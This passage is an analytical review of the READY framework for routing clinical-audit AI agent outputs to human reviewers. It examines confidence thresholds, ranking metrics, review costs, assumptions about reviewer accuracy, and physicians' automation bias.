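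Rare disasters are a problem for this procedure. The case study has 375 held-out cases, so a CVaR at the 99% level would rest on fewer than four of them. The paper says the right result then is "insufficient evidence". The sample could also miss a rare disaster entirely. If a catastrophe happens once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 375 has a 69% chance of containing none. Resampling can't produce a loss larger than the worst one in the original sample, so the upper bound could look reassuringly low.

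Another option in the paper is to limit the probability of a specific severe event. If the event never occurs in 375 independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its probability is still 0.8%, or one in 125. To show with the same confidence that the event is rarer than one in 1,000, an organisation would need about 3,000 independent cases without an occurrence.

The case study uses neither kind of severe-failure limit. Its success rule gives a wrong Yes the same weight as a wrong Lack of Data.

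### The case study reports review rates, not money

Although cost is one of READY's three main measures, the case study contains no money figures. It compares agent systems by review rate.

This makes no difference for a single system if k_m and k_h are constant, because the policy with the least review is then also the cheapest. It can matter when comparing systems, because some cost much more to run. In the earlier CliniCARE paper, Chatrath and colleagues report average costs per case ranging from $0.20 for GPT-5.4-mini to $2.05 for Opus 5 among the ten systems that run Anthropic, OpenAI or Google models.

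Combining the two papers gives the missing figures. The next table shows the total cost per case for three systems that qualify at the 76% target, at two assumed prices per review.

| System | Cost of a run | Review rate | Total if a review costs $5 | Total if a review costs $25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $1.51 | 21.3% | $2.58 | $6.84 |
| Sonnet 5 | $0.92 | 29.6% | $2.40 | $8.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.21 | 41.6% | $2.29 | $10.61 |

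The system that needs the least review is the cheapest of the three when each review costs $25, but the most expensive when each costs $5. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna cost the same at about $6.40 per review.

For clinical audits, $25 per review seems more realistic than $5. If a clinician's time costs $150 an hour, $25 pays for ten minutes and $5 for two, which is hardly enough to check an investigation of a hospital record. So review rate is probably a decent proxy for cost in this workflow. It would be a worse one for quick clerical checks, or for agents that run for hours on each case.

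The running costs are approximate. Some come from the harness and others from token counts. For the six open-weight systems, the CliniCARE paper gives only ranges, such as $0.20 to $1.08 for GLM 5.2. The researchers advise against comparing harnesses directly, partly because harnesses differ in how they report text that the model has already processed and can reuse at a discount.

Scale Labs does publish money figures elsewhere. Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI* is an interactive calculator that ranks 19 systems by total cost at a target the user chooses. At a target of 85%, with a review priced at $25, the cheapest are:

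| System | Cost of a run | Review rate | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | $0.92 | 35.2% | $9.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.51 | 33.2% | $9.81 |
| Opus 5 | $2.05 | 36.4% | $11.15 |
| GLM 5.2 | $1.08 | 43.1% | $11.85 |

Sonnet 5 ranks first because it is cheaper to run than GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 needs less review. The calculator uses the top of GLM 5.2's estimated range. At the bottom of that range, GLM 5.2 would cost $10.97 and move ahead of Opus 5.

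These totals are much lower than the READY paper's results imply. The paper found that every system needs review on more than 90% of cases once the target reaches 85%. For Sonnet 5, that would cost over $23 per case instead of the calculator's $9.72. The gap is probably because the calculator skips the safety margin and the test on unseen cases. Its review rates correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 750 but not out of 375, which suggests that Scale Labs chose and scored each threshold on the same full set. An organisation that budgeted from the calculator but then applied the paper's safety margin and test could pay for more than twice as much review as it had planned.

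### Why a new threshold needs no new runs

When review comes after the agent has finished, a new threshold changes only whether the agent or the reviewer decides the final answer, so the researchers can recalculate c, a, R and C from the saved answers. Agents often give different answers when they repeat a case, so results for two policies tested on separate runs could differ by luck. Applying every threshold to the same saved answers avoids this.

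Oversight during the work is different because a correction can change what the agent does next. Suppose that, in the kidney-injury audit, an agent starts its 48-hour window when the doctor ordered the scan, and a supervisor corrects it to the time of the scan itself. The agent would then look up a different set of creatinine readings and might reach a different verdict. The log of the original run contains neither the new search nor the new verdict, so measuring the effect of the correction requires running the agent again with a real or simulated supervisor.

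The same applies to approvals and takeovers, and to sending a finished answer back for another attempt. The two-route formula for R no longer fits, because the agent and the human may both have contributed to one answer. READY instead uses the general definition of reliability, which is the share of cases that succeed when the agent runs under that policy. The cost of running the agent must also be considered, since an interruption can shorten or lengthen its work.

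With 375 development cases and 375 held-out ones, a search over 20 thresholds takes 750 agent runs. A search over 20 ways of intervening, with one run per case for each, takes 375 × 20 runs to choose a policy and 375 more to test it, or 7,875 in all. At Sonnet 5's $0.92 per run, the second search costs about $7,200 instead of $690, not including the supervisors' pay. A simulated supervisor would be cheaper, but the result would then depend on how closely it resembled a real one.

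Chatrath and colleagues define this kind of oversight but don't test it, and leave large-scale trials to future work. This gap is significant for agents that do more than write reports, such as those that send payments or change a live database, because a review after the agent has finished may come too late.

### The testbed and Inspect AI

READY's testbed runs agents in Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset of samples, a *solver* that produces the answers, and a *scorer* that grades them. Each READY case becomes one sample, and the agent system takes the place of the solver. Inspect can run existing products such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are three of the four harnesses in the case study.

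Whoever sets up a READY evaluation has to write three specifications.

| Specification | What it contains | In the clinical-audit study |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The type of work, the population of cases, and the tools and data available to the agent | Audits of hospital records, with 750 cases and tools for searching them |
| Evaluation | The evaluator, the success rule and the routing signal | The verdict must match the reference, and the signal is stated confidence |
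| Deployment | The candidate policies, the target, the assumptions about reviewers and costs, and any limit on severe failures | Confidence thresholds, various targets including 76%, and reviewers who are right 90% of the time |

After the runs, READY extracts a short record for each case from Inspect's logs. Each record contains the agent's success or failure, the routing signal, the resources used, and the versions of everything involved, from the model to the success rule. READY calculates R and C using only these records and the deployment specification.

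Inspect also has some tools for overseeing an agent while it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* explains how a person or a program can check an agent's actions before they happen. For example, a policy can require a person to approve every command the agent tries to run on a computer, but let it read files without approval. The approver can allow the action, reject it, pass the decision to another approver or end the run. An automatic approver can also change the details of the action.

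The effect of such a policy depends partly on which software carries out the agent's actions. When Inspect carries them out, it handles each one separately, so rejecting one does not stop the others. When an outside product such as Claude Code carries them out, one rejection cancels every action the model proposed in the same step, and three rejected steps in a row end the run. The same approver with the same rules could therefore produce different reliability and costs in the two setups.

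## Whether an agent's confidence shows which cases need review

Routing cases by a confidence threshold saves work only if agents tend to be less confident when they are wrong. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require that raising the threshold should never make the accepted answers less accurate. Formally, a(τ₁) ≤ a(τ₂) for any two thresholds τ₁ < τ₂, where a(τ) is the accuracy of the answers accepted at threshold τ. They tolerate small reversals, which can occur by chance in any sample, as long as the general order holds.

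This condition doesn't require confidence to be *calibrated*, which would mean that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. An agent that states 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 99% would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration also isn't enough to meet the condition, because an agent that is right on 75% of cases could state 75% every time and be perfectly calibrated without showing which cases need review.

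### Two measures of ranking

Chatrath and colleagues measure the quality of the ranking in two ways. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The other measure, *AURC*, is the area under the *risk–coverage curve*, which plots the error rate among accepted answers (risk) against the share of answers accepted (coverage). AURC is roughly the average error rate as the organisation accepts more answers, so lower is better. Here is an invented example with five answers.

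| Stated confidence | Right? | Errors if the organisation accepts answers down to this one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| 90% | Yes | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| 80% | No | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 70% | Yes | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 60% | No | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AURC is 0.20, the average of the five error rates.

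If the two wrong answers had the two lowest confidences, AUROC would be 1, but AURC would still be 0.13 because the organisation eventually accepts the wrong answers too. If confidence were uninformative, AURC would be about 0.40, the overall error rate. So AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, unlike AUROC, which measures only the ranking.

### How well the 16 systems rank their answers

Chatrath and colleagues calculated both measures on the 375 development cases. The table gives half of the systems, in order of AUROC.

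| System | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 0.219 | 79.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 0.203 | 83.7% |
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 0.169 | 83.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 0.255 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 0.172 | 83.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 0.168 | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 0.222 | 79.2% |
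| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 0.261 | 74.5% |

Qwen 3.7 Plus has the highest AUROC of the 16 systems and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest. All beat chance, but none by a wide margin. Even for Qwen, when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher confidence in almost three pairs out of ten, counting ties as half.

The last column is a more practical measure. Qwen is right on 66.4% of all cases but on 79.8% of the half it is most confident about, a gain of 13.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gains only 3.6 points. Qwen is still less accurate on its most confident half than GPT-5.5 is on its own, because GPT-5.5 makes fewer errors overall.

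Qwen and MiniMax M3 have the same accuracy, overall and on the most confident half of their answers, but Qwen has a much better AURC. This is probably because MiniMax makes more errors at its highest confidence levels. Those errors affect AURC heavily because they remain among the accepted answers at almost every threshold.

### Are accuracy and good routing separate skills?

In the launch post, Xue and colleagues conclude that accuracy and knowing when to escalate are "different skills", because the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the 16 systems is close to zero (−0.12).

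Sixteen systems are too few to support this conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.58 to 0.40, so a moderately strong relationship in either direction would fit the data. Each AUROC has a standard error near 0.03, and the standard deviation across the 16 systems is only 0.037, so chance could explain much of the difference between systems. Such noise pulls a measured correlation towards zero.

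The result also depends on which systems are included and what counts as a failure. Without Qwen, which Xue and colleagues present as the clearest case, the correlation is 0.06. If answers with a process defect count as failures, the figures in the READY paper give a correlation of 0.23, and Opus 5 replaces Qwen as the system with the highest AUROC. None of these correlations is clearly different from zero, so the study hasn't found a relationship or ruled one out.

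The results do support a weaker claim, that systems of similar accuracy can differ in how well their confidence ranks answers. GPT-5.6 Luna (69.9% accurate) has an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.563 for the slightly more accurate Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evidence for a difference between any single pair is usually weak. The AUROCs of Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, the pair at the centre of the READY paper, differ by 0.080. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.042, so the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both systems worked on the same cases, so a paired test could settle whether the difference is significant, but it would require the case-by-case results.

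Unlike AUROC, AURC correlates strongly with accuracy (−0.80, with a 95% interval from about −0.93 to −0.50), so more accurate systems generally offer a better trade-off between errors and review. This is partly due to how AURC is calculated, since the risk–coverage curve always ends at the system's overall error rate. Even so, AUROC's correlation of −0.12 doesn't mean that accuracy hardly matters for deployment.

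### When an agent uses only a few confidence values

The agents gave their confidence as a percentage, but most used only a small part of the scale. Across the benchmark, the number of distinct values ranged from five for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 36 for GPT-5.4-mini. The Gemini models gave a confidence of 100% on up to 73% of cases.

A confidence threshold can't separate answers with the same confidence. If an agent states 100% confidence on 73 of 100 cases, the organisation can send at most 27 cases to review, unless it sends all 100. If it needs 40 reviews to reach its target, it has to review all 100. This is why Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified at the 76% target only when every case was reviewed.

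The problem also occurs outside clinical audits. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six language models on a confidence scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of answers. AUROC was still relatively high, but *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that a score with V distinct values allows at most V operating points, however well it ranks the answers.

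Reviewing a random selection of the tied answers would be a simple partial remedy, though the case study doesn't test it. On the held-out cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro and its reviewer reach 83.8% reliability with 33.6% of cases reviewed, or 90% with all of them reviewed. Sending about a fifth of the remaining answers to review at random would raise reliability to 85%, with a review rate of about 46%. Random selection makes no use of confidence within the tied group, but the organisation would not have to review every case.

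In seven of the 12,000 runs the agent stated no confidence, and in one other it produced no report. The researchers set the confidence to zero in all eight, so those cases go to review first.

### Sending every indeterminate verdict to a reviewer

The oversight policy in the case study does not take the verdict into account, even though some verdicts are much less reliable than others. These are the results on the held-out cases for all 16 systems combined.

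| Verdict given | Share right | Average stated confidence | AUROC within this verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 85.6% | 89.4% | 0.639 |
| No | 65.7% | 89.1% | 0.611 |
| Lack of Data | 54.4% | 83.9% | 0.614 |
| Medically Ambiguous | 33.6% | 79.7% | 0.668 |

Confidence falls far less than accuracy from the top of the table to the bottom. The agents are almost equally confident in their Yes and No answers, although the Yes answers are 20 points more accurate.

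Chatrath and colleagues tested, as a control, a policy that does use the verdict. It sends every indeterminate verdict to a reviewer, whatever the agent's confidence, and applies a confidence threshold only to Yes and No. They expected this to waste reviews, because "indeterminate" is often the right answer to an audit question and doesn't mean the agent needs help.

Across 496 combinations of system and reliability target, the control policy sent an average of 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. It sent more cases to review than confidence alone did in 206 of the 496 combinations.

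Some of that difference could come from gaps between the available thresholds, so the researchers also compared the least review each policy needed to reach a given reliability on the held-out cases. At 80% reliability, the control needed more review for 10 of the 16 systems, but 2.2 points less on average. At 85%, it needed more for 6 of 15 systems and 5.2 points less on average.

READY's explanation is that indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for definite ones. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would therefore improve the indeterminate verdicts a lot.

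READY still makes two structural objections to the control policy. The first is that the policy sets a minimum level of review that no threshold can lower. Opus 5 gave indeterminate verdicts on 19.2% of the held-out cases, so the control always sends at least that many to review, while using confidence alone reached 80% reliability with only 10.4% of cases reviewed. This is a real drawback for an organisation with a modest reliability target.

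The other reason is that the control works only because indeterminate verdicts happen to be unreliable in this benchmark, and the policy includes no check for whether that changes. A confidence threshold has the same weakness, because it also depends on a relationship measured in one set of cases. An organisation would have to keep checking either policy against new results.

The researchers also argue that a single threshold for all verdicts doesn't discard useful information, because confidence still ranks answers within each verdict. The last column of the table supports the claim about ranking, which means confidence adds information to the verdict, but it doesn't show that a single threshold discards nothing useful. The control experiment suggests that the verdict also adds information to confidence, and elsewhere the researchers agree that a policy using both would do better than either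 alone. The obvious next step is a separate threshold for each verdict, though the held-out half has only 14 Medically Ambiguous cases, too few to test one well for that verdict.

### When calibration does matter

Calibration matters when people treat an agent's confidence as a probability. A clinician who reads "95%" on a report may check it less carefully, and a manager with no scored cases to learn from might accept everything above 90%.

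In the CliniCARE paper, Chatrath and colleagues measure *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into ten bands of stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If an agent states 90% confidence on each of 100 cases and gets 70 right, the error is 0.20.

| System | Calibration error (all 750 cases) | AUROC (375 development cases) |
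|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.046 | 0.681 |
| Opus 5 | 0.064 | 0.680 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.090 | 0.652 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.153 | 0.601 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.187 | 0.711 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.563 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.262 | 0.618 |

Sonnet 5 has the lowest calibration error of the 16 systems and Gemini 3.5 Flash the highest. Qwen is best at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct, although its stated confidence is far from its accuracy. GPT-5.4 is better calibrated than Qwen but much worse at ranking its answers.

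An organisation with scored cases can fix calibration fairly easily. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 75% of the time, it can relabel them as 75%. As long as the relabelling keeps the answers in the same order, AUROC doesn't change, so the confidence figures become more accurate but the errors are no easier to find.

### Does repeating the run expose the errors?

Disagreement between repeated runs can show which cases need review only if an agent's errors vary from run to run. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on a subset of 148 CliniCARE cases to test consistency. Depending on the system, all three runs gave the same wrong verdict on 13.5% to 20.9% of cases. In their August post, they describe the models as "stably wrong, not randomly wrong" and conclude that running them again won't catch the error.

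Their own figures suggest a milder conclusion. The last two columns below follow from the published rates.

| System | Share of runs that were right | Cases where all three runs agreed | Right when all agreed | Right when they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 77.0% | 82% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 79.7% | 81% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.4% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 78.4% | 76% | 50% |
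| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 68.9% | 70% | 41% |

A verdict is much more likely to be right when all three runs agree on it. Reviewing only the cases where they disagree would catch 36% to 52% of the wrong answers. As a routing signal, agreement has an AUROC of roughly 0.61 to 0.70, about the same as stated confidence. It does better than confidence for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and worse for the two GPT-5.6 models. The comparison is rough because the 148 cases include a larger share of indeterminate ones.

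Measuring agreement between runs is also expensive. If each review costs $25, two extra runs of GPT-5.5 would have to cut the review rate by 12 percentage points to pay for themselves. And three runs give very few levels of agreement, so the organisation would again have few thresholds to choose from.

Other studies have found the same limit. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that, across 8,000 runs of four models, consistent behaviour goes with correct answers overall. On hard tasks, though, the answers were wrong in 52 of the 61 combinations of task and model where behaviour was consistent, and about 70% of those 52 were genuine errors. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), one small model failed all its attempts on 31 of 50 airline customer-service tasks, often by repeating much the same actions. Agreement between its runs predicted success worse than chance. Repeated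 runs are therefore least useful on tasks that an agent can't do at all, where a reviewer would help most.

### Overconfidence in other kinds of agents

The clinical-audit agents were overconfident, and coding agents seem to be much more so. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then examined each finished solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

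| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates made before any work began had slightly higher AUROCs, between 0.53 and 0.64, possibly because a plausible-looking solution reassures the agent that reviews it. But the samples are small and the differences are not statistically significant. The researchers also asked for estimates partway through the work. For two of the three models, confidence usually fell as the work progressed, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

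Results from customer-service tasks are no better. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports close-to-chance AUROCs for stated confidence, 0.485 and 0.523 in the airline and retail domains. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

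These models and tasks differ from READY's in many ways, so the comparison can't explain why clinical audits gave better results. It does show that an organisation should measure how well stated confidence works as a signal in a new workflow before relying on it.

Tools may be one source of overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident because the information they retrieve can be unreliable. The clinical agents also relied on retrieval, and the tests they found misled many of them in the cirrhosis case described earlier. A confidence threshold of 80% would have accepted 12 of the 13 wrong answers in that case and sent two of the three right ones to review.

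### Better signals and their cost

The simplest way to improve the estimates is to change the prompt. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, though neither gain was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered all estimates by about the same amount, which improved calibration but not ranking. Applying a standard statistical correction to the original estimates improved calibration more.

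The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per case instead of $0.23. At $25 per human review, the savings cover the extra $0.29 if the review rate falls by 1.2 percentage points. A clinical version might ask the agent to look for missing evidence or prohibited shortcuts before stating its confidence, but READY hasn't tested one.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests a method called experiential confidence estimation. The tenth of answers it ranked most confident were right 98% of the time, compared with 90% when answers were ranked by stated confidence and 87% when ranked by agreement among ten samples. Setting aside the least confident 10% of cases raised accuracy on the rest by 4.8 points on average, and by 8.7 points (from 80.5% to 89.2%) for Gemini 3.5 Flash on a benchmark of everyday app tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash is also one of the 16 models in the READY study, where it used only about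 five confidence values, so its stated confidence may understate how predictable its errors are. The method had a smaller advantage among low-confidence answers. Its least confident fifth contained 50% of all errors, compared with 45% for stated confidence.

Some methods produce finer scores. In *The Score Granularity Gap*, combining the answers to ten sub-questions or rephrasings gives more distinct values, but takes ten model calls instead of one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a model to produce a numerical score directly, instead of writing its confidence in words. On mathematics problems, this gave 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 to 22 for stated confidence, and lowered AURC from at least 0.050 to 0.026. An organisation that only rents access to a closed model generally can't do this training itself.

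Training can also improve the stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for confidence that matched how their tasks turned out, which made their confidence useful early in a run without reducing their success rate. The agents got better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. The first ability is more useful for READY's purposes, because an organisation normally runs each case once and needs to know which cases to check. Most of the evidence comes from small models in two text-based games, and a third test, on web shopping, was inconclusive.

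## How much the result depends on the human reviewer

No human reviewed any of the escalated cases in the clinical-audit study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of them right, regardless of which agent escalated the case or how hard it was. They offer no evidence for the 90% figure.

The published reliability figures depend heavily on the assumption about the reviewer. At the 76% target, the hypothetical reviewer supplies about 100 of the 321 correct answers in Sonnet 5's result. Kimi K2.7 Code sends two-thirds of its cases to review, and the reviewer supplies about 229 of its 323 correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro sends every case to review, so the reviewer supplies all of its correct answers.

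### Varying the assumed success rate

Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole calculation with five reviewer success rates. For each rate, they chose and tested a policy for each of the 16 systems at each of 31 reliability targets up to 85%, or 496 policies per rate.

| Assumed reviewer success rate | Average review rate | Policies that qualified | Highest target met without reviewing everything |
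|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 318 | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 472 | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | 469 | at least 85% |
| 95% | 44.6% | 467 | at least 85% |
| 100% | 38.9% | 463 | at least 85% |

If reviewers are right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the average review rate rises by 23 percentage points. At $25 per review, that adds almost $6 to the average cost per case. With the 80% reviewers, 311 of the 496 policies send every case to review. The paper describes these policies as qualifying without really deploying the agent, but some of them can't qualify, because reviewing every case with 80% accuracy can't meet a target above 80%.

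Slightly fewer policies qualify as reviewers improve from 85% to 100% accuracy. This is because when the assumed reviewer is better, the search picks a looser policy that accepts more of the agent's answers without review, and that policy sometimes fails on new cases.

The effect on individual systems varies a lot. These are the review rates at the 76% target:

| System | Reviewers right 80% of the time | 90% | 100% |
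|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 10.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 41.6% | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 33.6% |

The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, the paper's main example, is 9.6 points with the assumed 90% reviewers, 27.2 points with 80% reviewers, and 1.6 points with perfect reviewers. So the practical value of Sonnet 5's better confidence signal depends heavily on how reliable the reviewers are, which nobody measured.

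### The weakest reviewer each policy can tolerate

READY also calculates a *break-even* reviewer success rate, the lowest rate at which a policy, once chosen, still qualifies. To qualify, a policy needs a lower confidence bound (a value that the true reliability exceeds with 95% confidence) at or above the target. Each point off the reviewer's success rate lowers this bound by one point times the review rate, so:

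break-even rate = 0.90 − (lower bound − target) / review rate

Sonnet 5's lower bound is 82.6%, 6.6 points above the 76% target. With 29.6% of cases under review, the reviewer's success rate can fall from the assumed 90% to a break-even rate of 67.7% before the policy fails. GPT-5.6 Luna's lower bound is 76.4%, only 0.4 points above the target, and 41.6% of its cases are reviewed. Its break-even rate is 89.0%, so its result depends almost entirely on the 90% assumption. GPT-5.4 is in between, at 80.5%.

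The break-even rates are less alarming than the sensitivity analysis. With 80% reviewers, nine of the 16 systems send every case to review at the 76% target, but eight of those nine have break-even rates below 80%. Of these eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro needs full review even with 90% reviewers. The other seven, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, would still qualify at 80% with only part of their work reviewed if an organisation kept the policies chosen for 90% reviewers.

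The two analyses differ because the researchers choose each policy with a five-point safety margin. For a 76% target, they aim for an estimated reliability of 81% on the development cases, which a reviewer who is 80% accurate can't reach even by checking every case. Much of the extra review at 80% accuracy is therefore due to the safety margin.

### How many errors the reviewer has to fix

The reviewer's 90% success rate includes cases the agent had already got right, which is partly why it sounds modest. The paper's figures can be used to separate these cases from the agent's errors. The last two columns assume that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one.

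| System | Cases reviewed | Agent already right | Errors to fix for a 90% success rate | Errors to fix to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 111 | 61 | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 147 | 82 | 77% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 156 | 81 | 79% | 77% |

To match the assumption, reviewers would have to correct nearly four in five of the agent's errors without making any of its right answers wrong. If they made some wrong, they would have to correct even more of the errors.

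Stating the assumption this way would make it easier to compare with evidence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates error-checking in the US food-assistance programme, states its own assumption this way. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and then tries 60% and 100%. When only the AI's flags decided what people reviewed, 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target with a 60% correction rate and 21 with a 100% rate.

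### Does reliability top out at the reviewer's accuracy?

One of the three main findings in the launch post by Xue and colleagues is that "reliability tops out at the human reviewer's own accuracy". According to READY's formula, this is true only under a condition that the post leaves out.

Reliability is a weighted average of the agent's accuracy on the answers that skip review (a) and the reviewer's success rate on the rest (a_h), so it can't exceed the higher of the two. The reviewer's success rate is the upper limit only when a_h is higher than a. Chatrath and colleagues state this condition, and it holds throughout their case study, which assumes a reviewer success rate of 90%.

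It stops holding in READY's own sensitivity analysis. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time and a 76% target, Sonnet 5 sends 156 of the 375 held-out cases to review. It gets about 190 of the other 219 right (86.8%), and the reviewers get about 125 of their 156 right. Together, they get 315 of the 375 right, or 84%, which is four points better than the reviewers alone. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since even the lower confidence bound, about 81.4%, is above 80%.

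The paper obscures this result by stating that, with 80% reviewers, no policy with less than full review can exceed 77.5% reliability. That figure is the highest *target* at which such a policy qualified, and the reliability the policy achieved can be higher, as it is here.

If an organisation whose reviewers are right 80% of the time believed the launch post, it would wrongly rule out an arrangement that is 84% reliable. It might also add more review to improve reliability, but sending every Sonnet 5 case to those reviewers would lower reliability to 80%. This situation will become more common if agents get better and reviewers don't.

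The phrase "own accuracy" is also misleading, because a_h in the formula measures how often a case is right after review. A reviewer may be more or less accurate with the agent's report than without it.

### Escalated cases may be harder for people too

The case study applies the same 90% human success rate to every reviewed case, but a confidence threshold sends reviewers the cases on which the agent is least sure. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 is right on 84% of the answers that skip review and only 55% of those that go to the reviewer. If people find the same cases hard, their success rate on reviewed cases will be lower than their average over all cases.

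In the benchmark's own label check, clinicians agreed with the reference verdict in only 75% of the sampled cases on which the three reference models had split. A reviewer success rate of 75% would be enough for Sonnet 5's policy to qualify, but not for GPT-5.4's or GPT-5.6 Luna's.

An agent and a person may not find the same things difficult, though. If an agent counts 48 hours from the wrong time in a kidney audit, an experienced clinician could spot the mistake quickly. But a missing test result may leave both of them unsure.

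Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer's success rate may change with the threshold, because a policy that escalates fewer cases may escalate harder ones. Their sensitivity analysis doesn't capture this, because it raises or lowers the rate for all policies together. If the most doubtful cases are also the hardest to review, the analysis favours systems with low review rates, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.

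### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer may also accept it too readily, a tendency known as *automation bias*. Several recent experiments have measured how often professionals do this.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six cases. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group with planted errors. Their leading diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively.

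Those averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. Consulting the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants did so. The trial is a useful comparison for READY because about half of the advice was wrong, much like the agents' answers on escalated cases. But it had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have alone.

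Reviewers are more likely to accept an error when the evidence for it looks convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

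The physicians' response to wrong advice depended on whether the AI's citations seemed to support it. When a physician had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, the physician gave up the right answer in 2 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, and in 15 of 23 cases if at least one did. These numbers are small, but the difference is large. Clinical-audit agents also cite evidence for their verdicts, and in the cirrhosis case described earlier, many cited real test results that didn't justify the conclusion.

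Physicians can also miss errors in text they are supposed to check before sending. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a clinical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. A reviewer who fixed only a third of the agent's errors would be just good enough for Sonnet 5's policy, but would fall far short of what the 90% assumption requires.

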